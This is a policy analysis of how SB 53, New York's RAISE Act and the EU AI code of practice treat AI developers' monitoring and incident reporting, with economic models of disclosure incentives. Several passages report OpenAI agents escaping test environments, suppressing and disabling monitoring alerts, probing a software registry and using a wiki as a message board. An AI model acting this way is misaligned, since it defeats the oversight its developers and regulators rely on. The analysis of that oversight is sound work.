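Outsiders have twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in its safety report on the model that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune also reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

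The Midas Project's September 2026 allegation concerned OpenAI's newer framework, which sets out four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and three tiers for rating a model's capabilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. It had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not cover loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

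The watchdog's case is stronger on loss of control than on harmful manipulation or cyberattacks. OpenAI promised less than the press account suggests, because it undertook to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". For harmful manipulation, it defined no tiers and called its approach exploratory. For cyberattacks, it published a rating on its other scale, which put Astra at the highest level. For loss of control, however, OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of the risk, and SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments and their results when it releases a new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of the estimate if it made one, and may have broken its framework if it did not. Its best defence may be that it called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory too.

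The allegation concerns missing paperwork, which anyone could detect by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety reports it published for each model. A broken promise about monitoring would be much harder to detect, because only the company can see whether its staff open alerts. Third-party audits could have checked whether companies followed their own plans, but legislators removed a provision on them from an earlier draft of SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The Midas Project also cannot sue over a breach.

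California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can demand internal records. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face hack, and his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, alleging in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The caption cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute rather than SB 53. Those older laws let the state challenge poor monitoring without first showing that the company broke a specific commitment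 in its framework. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they give OES in writing, even when nothing has gone wrong.

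The word "any" weakens the rule, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Its framework is again what prevents this, because it has to describe how the developer assesses these risks. The summaries also concern internal use, so a company could send every required summary without examining any customer's account.

They might do more to expose containment incidents. A company can hardly assess the risk that its models will evade oversight without asking whether any of them has already done so. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in his complaint that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A framework must address that kind of behavior. But the act does not define "internal use", and a developer could argue that a model in training or under test is not yet in use. If so, the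 summaries could omit the Hugging Face hack, which happened while the models were being tested. OES receives only the summary, and the act does not expressly allow it to ask for the full assessment.

### The ban on false statements

Every frontier developer must avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also avoid such statements about their compliance with their frameworks, and only large developers face a fine. The ban does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

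The ban on misleading statements does not require a company to look, because the company can comply by keeping quiet, but it does affect a company that wants to reassure people. Suppose a developer switches off the classifiers that would detect anyone using its model to plan a biological attack, then announces that it has seen no sign of such use. The announcement is literally true but misleading, because readers will assume the company was looking. The company would find it hard to show that the statement was reasonable, so the cautious course is to look first or say nothing.

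The state makes a similar argument under the older laws in its lawsuit. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. If the court accepts that such assurances were deceptive, developers will have a reason either to monitor as they say they do or to make weaker claims about their monitoring.

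### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has stopped monitoring. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or colleagues with power to investigate, and may not retaliate if they do. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

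The act would probably cover an employee who reviews alerts about weapons, but probably not an engineer who maintains the logs or a salesperson who agreed not to keep a customer's data. The definition excludes contractors, so if a company hires an outside firm to review flagged conversations, the act does not protect the people who know most about them. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and the San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the result to the newspaper as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft, complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

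SB 53 can protect employees before harm occurs, although the newspaper concluded otherwise. The requirement of death or injury helps to determine who is a covered employee, but it does not limit what that employee may disclose. A covered employee may disclose a substantial danger before anyone is hurt, or a violation of the act that has hurt no one.

For monitoring, the right to report a violation is the more useful of the two grounds, because a company that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation. An employee who sees that the company has abandoned a review it promised can go to the Attorney General without having to show grounds for fearing a catastrophe. Staff who are not covered employees can also report violations, under a general provision of California's Labor Code that SB 53 expressly preserves. But if the company never promised the review, there is no violation to report,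 and an employee who thinks the monitoring is inadequate must show grounds for fearing a catastrophe.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for covered employees to raise these concerns anonymously. The company must give anyone who raises a concern monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. A board that received these reports could not easily claim later that it didn't know about the problems in them.

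### New York and Illinois

City & State New York, as quoted by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that Governor Hochul's draft of the amended RAISE Act used language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53. To the extent that the final act keeps California's rule on frameworks, a developer's promises will bind it in New York too, with the same weakness that the developer chooses what to promise. For whistleblowers, New York instead relies on its existing law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the danger is not catastrophic. Illinois wrote its own statute, so a developer would have to check separately whether a published promise is enforceable there.

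When a company uses one framework for several jurisdictions, a commitment it made to satisfy one law can be enforceable under another. OpenAI's document serves both as its California framework and as the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice. Anything OpenAI promises in it to satisfy European officials could therefore support a claim by California's Attorney General, unless OpenAI limits the promise to Europe. It has limited some promises this way. For example, it undertakes to update its report on a model when new evidence undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as after a serious incident, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act.

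## What must developers look for under the EU code?

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty to track incidents comes from the statute itself, whereas in California a developer has to look for incidents only as far as it has promised to in its own framework.

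The duty applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines this as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

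A provider could read "keep track of" as a duty to record the serious incidents it hears about, but not to search for others. The AI Office could reply that keeping track of incidents includes looking for them. It could also cite the preceding paragraph, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the use of their models. A company can hardly assess those risks without evidence of how people use its model. But neither paragraph mentions monitoring customers, and the detail comes from a separate document.

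The EU code is the general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk, and the text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

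### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the chapter commits signatories to "appropriate post-market monitoring" from the day a model goes on the market until the company retires it. The main purposes of the monitoring are to help the company judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and decide whether to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office, before release, why the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories also promise to make their best efforts to gather information for forecasting when their models will reach a higher tier of risk.

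Some of the requirements are firm. The company must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and about what its tools and setting allow it to do. It must monitor the model inside any of its own products built on it, such as a chatbot. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can ordinarily delay their publications by no more than 30 business days.

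The choice of methods is much looser. The chapter lists eleven examples:

- Hearing from people: user feedback, reporting channels (anonymous if need be), incident forms, rewards for finding faults, and regular talks with those the model affects.
- Watching public sources: software repositories, known malware, forums and social media, for patterns of use.
- Supporting outside research: community-run tests and public leaderboards, and scientific study of the model.
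- Examining what the company itself holds: privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, information about users who broke the rules and the incidents that followed, and features hidden from outsiders, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Signatories have to "take into account" these methods, but they do not have to use them. A company could consider analysing its logs, decide against it, and rely instead on feedback forms and a team that reads forums. It might then never see a criminal's requests if the criminal does not post about them online.

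A company's freedom to choose how it monitors is limited, because the chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Feedback forms are not suitable for detecting someone secretly working on a nerve agent. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so a company that chose minimal monitoring would have to defend that choice to a regulator.

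### Misusers or risk estimates

The purposes in Measure 3.5 concern the model's overall risk, and a company can meet them without catching individual misusers. Suppose a company analyses a random one per cent of conversations and finds a new way to get round the model's refusals to answer questions about pathogens. The company has learned that its case for the model's safety may no longer hold, which is what the measure is for, but it has missed about 99 per cent of the people who used the trick. Measure 3.5 does not require it to find the others, close their accounts or call the police.

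Sampling would work poorly for the rarest and worst misuse, though. If only five people are using a model to make a weapon, a one per cent sample will probably include none of their conversations, and the company will underestimate the risk. An accurate assessment of weapons risk may therefore require something close to a search for individuals. The AI Office could argue that monitoring is not "appropriate" without such a search, but the text does not settle the point.

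The chapter covers the screening of individual conversations separately, under safety mitigations, where monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs is one example of a safeguard a signatory might choose. If a signatory chooses this safeguard and relies on the filter to argue that its model is safe, it must test how well the filter works, including against people who try to defeat it. A signatory may therefore end up committed to catching individuals, but through its own safety case rather than the rule on monitoring. The emphasis on overall risk is also easier to reconcile with EU law on online platforms, which forbids general monitoring obligations.

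The EU approach improves most on the state laws in its treatment of near misses, which the chapter defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a developer foils a poisoning plot, it need not tell California or New York. Under the code, a near miss may be a reason to update the Model Report, and the developer must give the AI Office any update within five business days of approving it. However, a near miss requires an update only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermined the case for the model's safety, and the developer may conclude that catching the plot strengthened that case.

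A company must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed.

### Finding and reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the chapter adds detail to the Act's duty to keep track of incidents. Signatories must consider using the methods in Measure 3.5 for this purpose too. Whether or not they use those methods, they must review other sources of information, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, and for companies that build on the model, to report incidents to the signatory or the authorities, by telling them which direct reporting channels exist.

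The obligation to review outside sources is the clearest monitoring duty in any of the laws discussed so far, but it requires the company to check public information, not monitor its own customers. A company following it would find an attack that had already made the news but miss a fraud whose victims never learned that a model was involved.

The chapter's introduction says signatories should gather evidence in advance because information about what led to an incident is often dispersed, and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it. LaRoche objected that the state laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep. The code addresses this only in part. It requires companies to keep the documentation they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs.

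The required content of the reports gives companies some reason to keep more records. The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's role, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The final report must add a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe related patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses. Companies cannot supply most of this without records of the conversations. But they have to provide the information only "to the best of their knowledge" and may record that they lack an item, so not knowing something is not in itself a breach.

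The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due after the company becomes aware of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
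| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code allows late initial reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. California sets the same 15-day deadline for reports to OES for every kind of harm, although the 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies. It does not require developers to follow up their first report.

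The thresholds are also far lower than in the American laws. If a customer misuses a model and one person dies, the incident belongs in the table above, whereas California and New York count misuse only when it causes harm on a catastrophic scale. Both state definitions also exclude cyberattacks carried out under meaningful human supervision, but the code does not. More of what monitoring finds will therefore be reportable in Europe.

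Like California and New York, the EU makes the duty to report depend on what the company knows. The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that never becomes aware never has to report. A company that knows an attacker used its model, but not whether the answers helped, must report without waiting for proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that they did. This standard is close to New York's reasonable-belief trigger, and it is wider than California's "discovering" if that word is read to require confirmation.

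The code therefore differs from the state laws mainly in its separate commitment to look for incidents. The company still decides how sensitive its classifiers should be, how many alerts people read and how quickly, and how long it keeps logs. Its resources for handling an incident must be appropriate to the incident's severity and how far the model was involved, but it cannot know either until someone has looked.

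### Who has to follow the code

Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the summer of 2025, Meta said it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains Measure 3.5 and Commitment 9, so xAI accepted the same monitoring commitments as companies that signed the whole code.

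A company that does not sign the code is still subject to the Act. *Article 55(2)* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission will probably compare the company's methods with those in the code. But the company never promised post-market monitoring, so it could argue that the Act requires it only to track incidents and assess risks, and that it does both by other means.

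Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under Article 55 of the Act, but the code is not a statute that the Commission enforces line by line. If a signatory neglected its monitoring, the Commission would argue that the company had failed to track incidents or assess risk as the Act requires. The broken commitment would be strong evidence of that failure.

The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that ignored Measure 3.5 during the code's first year therefore risked no penalty under the Act.

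### Enforcement since August 2026

So far, the Commission has requested information from providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler is probably right because his firm represents providers. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one on safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models once they are on the market, and the other on copyright and training data.

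Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that more than thirty companies had received requests for information, which come before any formal investigation. Mondaq attributes that number to the requests about copyright alone, so the Commission may have asked far fewer companies about monitoring.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report, which it had not independently verified, that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received the requests. Both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's containment incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name any company when she said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered "monitoring how models are used".

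The Commission has stronger powers in reserve. It can evaluate a model itself, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules on access, independent experts and fine proceedings that came into force on 10 August 2026. It can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that would far exceed California's $1 million. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). As of mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

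Two disputes could limit what these powers achieve. One is over how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office but filed no report on a separate episode involving RubyGems, a software registry that outside researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) noted that the Act does not make the severity threshold clear, and suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws in RubyGems.

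It is less clear whether OpenAI reported a third episode, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to coverage of the wiki in Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Both accounts could be accurate if Regnier meant the report about Hugging Face, since he would not say when the report had arrived.

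The other dispute is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. According to Hardwareluxx, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so specialists doubt that it covers the summer's escapes. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

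Signatories have promised more than the sceptics think the Act requires, because Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the Act, so if a court held that the Act does not cover test environments, the Commission would have nothing to enforce there. This problem does not arise when customers misuse a released model.

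### One case under three laws

A hypothetical case of misuse shows how the EU rules fit with those of California and New York. On day 1, an attacker kills more than fifty people with a toxin made with expert help from a model. The same day, a classifier flags the attacker's account, but the alert stays in a queue until day 20, when an analyst reads the conversations, recognises the toxin from the news and strongly suspects a link. On day 30, the developer confirms that this customer carried out the attack with the model's help. On day 40, a newspaper reports the model's role. All three laws apply to the developer, which has signed the EU code, and the attack meets each law's threshold.

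| | What starts the clock | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "Discovering" the incident | Day 30 if discovery means confirmation, day 20 if strong evidence is enough | Day 45 or day 35 |
| New York | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Day 20 | Day 23 |
| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement, with at least a reasonable suspicion that it contributed to the deaths | Day 20 | Day 30 |

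The EU date assumes that the analyst's discovery counts as awareness. The company could argue that on day 20 it did not yet know that its customer was the attacker, that it became aware of the model's involvement only on day 30, and that it therefore had until day 40 to report. The AI Office would answer that the reference to reasonable suspicion would mean little if the company could wait for confirmation. New York's wording leaves less room for the company's argument. If California's "discovering" means confirmation, OES could learn of the attack from the press five days before the developer's report was due.

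The EU deadline could be the earliest of the three for a different kind of harm. If the attacker had used the model to seriously and irreversibly disrupt the power grid, the company would have had to report by day 22, a day before New York's deadline.

No reporting period starts on day 1 unless a court or regulator decides that a company knows whatever its software has flagged. Otherwise, the 19 days the alert spent in the queue do not make any of the reports late. California and New York do not set a deadline for reading alerts, and could object to the delay only if the company had promised faster review in its framework.

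The AI Office has a better argument. In both Article 55 and Commitment 9, "without undue delay" can apply to tracking incidents as well as reporting them. Leaving an alert about a mass-casualty weapon unread for 19 days, while the attack is in the news, suggests that the company's processes were not appropriate. The company would reply that the code sets no time limit for reviewing alerts and that this one was among thousands. It might win if it had a sensible system for reading the most dangerous alerts first and that system missed this one. It would probably lose if it had no system, or too few people to run one.

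A company with no classifier would have no unread alert to explain. Under the state laws, it would be no worse off than the company with the queue. Under the code, if the AI Office asked, it would have to justify having no way to notice such a customer, which ought to be harder than justifying a delay.

Finally, suppose the company has the classifier but nobody reads the alert, and nobody there sees the newspaper story until day 60. On a strict reading of actual knowledge, all three reporting periods start on day 60, so a prompt report would be on time in each case. But a signatory to the EU code has also committed to reviewing media reports, so the AI Office could fault it for missing the story for twenty days after publication, as well as for leaving the alert unread.

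## Does reporting only what is known reward not looking?

To some extent, yes. If a company must report every incident it learns of, and reporting has downsides for the company, it has less reason to look for incidents, because it doesn't have to report those it never notices. How much this matters depends on what the company gains by finding out early and what it loses when somebody else finds out first. Economists have studied similar problems in firms that test their products for hazards and in companies that police their own employees.

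### Testing a product when the results must come out

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered a seller who can test a product at no cost. Buyers know this, so if no law requires disclosure, they take silence as a sign of a bad result. A seller with a middling result would rather publish it than let buyers assume the worst, and in the end sellers test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose what they know, buyers take silence to mean only that the seller did not test, and sellers may stop testing. A disclosure rule can therefore leave buyers knowing less than they would without it.

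Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, made testing costly and let the cost vary from firm to firm. Without a disclosure rule, silence is now ambiguous because the firm may have found something bad or may never have tested. In their notation, *h* is the harm a buyer should expect from the product, and *q* is the probability that a silent firm knows nothing. Buyers expect a silent firm's product to cause this much harm:

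E(h | silent) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h is at least E(h | silent))

The first term covers firms that never tested, whose products are average. The second covers firms that tested and are hiding the result. A firm publishes its result only if it is better than the estimate that combines the two. Firms with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for firms that never tested.

Some figures from their appendix illustrate the effect on testing. Nine in ten buyers value a product at $5 and the rest at $7. The product costs nothing to make, and the firm pays no compensation for the harm it causes, which is $4 with a probability of 80 per cent and $6 otherwise. In the first case, disclosure is mandatory. Buyers of an untested product expect $4.40 of harm, so the firm can charge 60 cents and sell to everyone. If it tests and finds $4 of harm, it can charge $1 and still sell to everyone.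 If it finds $6, it can also charge $1, but only the buyers who value the product at $7 will buy, so it earns 10 cents per potential buyer. Testing raises the firm's average earnings per potential buyer from 60 cents to 82 cents, so the test is worth 22 cents.

Suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms have tested. Buyers expect about $4.67 of harm from a silent firm and will pay it only 33 cents. A firm that tests earns $1 after a good result and 33 cents after a bad one, which it hides. That averages 87 cents, about 53 cents more than it would earn without testing. If testing costs 40 cents per potential buyer, the firm will test under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure.

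Earlier writers had noticed that firms learn more when they don't have to disclose what they find. Polinsky and Shavell added that the public can be better off as a result. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news and lets them judge untested products correctly, but voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so buyers hear more good news. Either rule can be better for the public, and the paper gives no simple condition for telling which.

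A manufacturer can advertise a good test result, but an AI developer that looks for catastrophic misuse and finds none has nothing to report and little to advertise, which weakens its incentive to look. However, the developer's reports go to a state office in confidence, so a report does not automatically drive away customers, as a manufacturer's bad test result would. Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that the state can discover, at least some of the time, whether a firm has information, and they point to subpoenas and testimony under oath as ways to do so. California's Attorney General has these powers but must suspect something before using them.

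The paper also notes that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, it should require them to disclose everything they find, because the disclosure rule could not then discourage testing. Real regulators know too little to do this well. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier.

### An invented developer

An example with invented figures shows how these incentives might affect monitoring. A developer faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a reportable event. Without monitoring, it has a 20 per cent chance of learning about the event, from the police or the press. Monitoring costs $2 million a year and raises that chance to 80 per cent. The developer reports every event it knows about, and each report costs it $10 million in legal work, investigations and lost business. Discovering an event early is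 worth *B* to the developer, including the benefit of avoiding lawsuits and the loss of customers.

Each year, monitoring has a 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.06 probability of revealing an event that the developer would otherwise have missed, or about one event every 17 years. The extra reports cost an average of 0.06 × $10 million = $0.6 million a year, which brings the total annual cost of monitoring to $2.6 million. Monitoring therefore pays only if 0.06*B* exceeds $2.6 million, which means *B* must exceed about $43 million. If reports cost nothing, *B* would have to exceed only about $33 million.

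The difference is the $10 million cost of one report, because each extra discovery requires one extra report. A reporting duty therefore changes the decision only if *B* is between $33 million and $43 million. Below $33 million the developer would not monitor even without the duty, and above $43 million it would monitor despite the duty. In this example, the cost of monitoring is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the reports.

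The proportions change with the assumptions:

| Assumption | *B* needed if reports cost nothing | *B* needed if each report costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $33 million | $43 million |
| Reportable events are three times as likely | $11 million | $21 million |
| Monitoring also saves $1.5 million a year in fraud and copying | $8 million | $18 million |
| The developer would learn of half of all events without monitoring | $67 million | $77 million |

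Reporting duties most affect a developer's decision whether to monitor when reportable events are common or monitoring is cheap. The EU code makes far more harms reportable than the state laws do, so its reporting rules are likely to discourage monitoring more than California's, although reporting a smaller harm probably hurts the developer less. This is one reason for the code to include a separate commitment to monitor.

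Suppose *B* is $20 million. Early discovery is then worth $1.2 million a year on average, which is $1.4 million less than the cost of monitoring. A $1 million penalty for not monitoring would not close the gap even if the state imposed it every year. If reports cost nothing, the gap would be $0.8 million and the same penalty would be enough. If the state caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed $5.6 million to close the $1.4 million gap. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so about a one-in-200 chance of paying it would close the same gap.

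*B* includes only the developer's own gains. If early discovery also spares the public $100 million of harm that the developer would never have to pay for, monitoring is worth $6 million a year to the public and costs $2 million. But a developer whose *B* is $20 million still would not monitor. Polinsky and Shavell find a similar gap in product testing. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm that must disclose what it learns gains exactly half of what society gains from the test.

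### When a company can hide what it finds

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer reports everything it knows. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model when people would do that. A person who has caused harm can confess and pay a fixed sum, or stay silent and risk a larger penalty. People confess if the fixed sum is no more than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a 20 per cent chance and a $50 million penalty, a company would confess if the fixed sum were $10 million or less.

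An authority that sets the penalty for those who confess at exactly that level loses no deterrence, because the expected penalty for causing harm stays the same. It also saves money, since it no longer has to investigate the people who confess. Kaplow and Shavell think that actual discounts are often too small to achieve this. They also argue that the discount should shrink as the authorities gather evidence, so a company that comes forward after a newspaper has exposed it should get only a small one.

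If a hidden incident had a one in five chance of coming out, the expected fine under California's $1 million maximum would be at most $200,000. The fine alone would therefore persuade a developer to report only if reporting cost less than that. Each report costs the hypothetical developer $10 million, so if it reports, it does so to avoid the other consequences of the public learning that it had hidden something.

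Suppose a hidden event has a 10 per cent chance of coming out, and the cover-up would cost an extra $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Silence costs $5 million on average, less than reporting, so the developer says nothing. Monitoring now pays once *B* exceeds $38 million instead of $43 million. A developer with a *B* of $40 million will therefore monitor if it can hide what it finds, but not if it has to report. Polinsky and Shavell found the same pattern in product testing.

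The public might prefer either outcome. The developer that monitors and hides knows about a reportable event in 8 per cent of years and can act on it, for example by closing the attacker's account, but it reports nothing to OES. The developer that does not monitor knows about one in 2 per cent of years and reports it. Hiding events does less damage than not monitoring if closing accounts prevents most of the harm, but it may do more if the state or other companies need the information to stop the next attack.

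A stronger penalty for concealment changes this only up to a point. If the chance of exposure rises to 30 per cent, concealment has an expected cost of $15 million, so the developer reports, and *B* must again exceed $43 million for monitoring to pay. Raising the penalty beyond that does not discourage monitoring further, because the developer now bears the cost of reporting instead of the penalty for concealment.

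Kaplow and Shavell also consider why people fail to report. Some think they are unlikely to get caught, and some underestimate the penalty. Others do not know what they have done, such as a firm that does not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Kaplow and Shavell do not consider whether anyone would choose not to know. But their model suggests that people would not choose ignorance when the penalty is for causing the harm, because someone who never noticed the harm pays the same as someone who kept quiet about it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the fine is for failing to report an incident after discovering it.

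### Liability for what nobody found

Suppose the developer in the invented example must also pay for events it misses, at an average of $20 million each in damages. Each event it finds and reports costs $10 million in all, because the law gives a discount to companies that come forward. Finding an event now saves the developer $10 million. Monitoring pays once *B* exceeds about $23 million, a lower threshold than if no reporting law existed. The duty to report rewards not monitoring only if the developer escapes the cost of the events it misses.

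Courts could create this kind of incentive through ordinary liability for harm. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied people who can find out how dangerous an activity is before they choose their precautions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain his finding that strict liability, which makes injurers pay for harm however careful they were, leads people to learn as much as they should. Because they will have to pay for any harm they cause, they gain from knowing how much care to take.

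Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it was careless. Whether that gives people enough reason to learn about risks depends partly on whether courts also consider the decision not to find out. If a court asked only whether a developer responded sensibly to the alerts its staff had read, and not whether the developer should have read the others, it would have little reason to read more.

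These results assume that victims sue and that the injurer can pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that liability gives weaker incentives when either assumption fails, and that combining it with regulation is generally better than using either alone. Both assumptions look doubtful for misuse of AI. People who lose their savings to a fraud may never learn that the criminals used a model. A mass poisoning could cause more harm than the developer could pay for, and the developer's lawyers would argue that the poisoner was responsible.

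Insurance can further weaken the incentive to look. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, people may prefer not to know their risk even though the information is free and helps them choose the right precautions. A company that learns it is high-risk faces higher costs, whereas one that has not looked can insure at an average price. Insurers can counter this by charging customers with bad records more at renewal, but a company that has never had a catastrophe has no such record.

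The people who decide how much to monitor may not expect to pay either. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay out of their own pockets.

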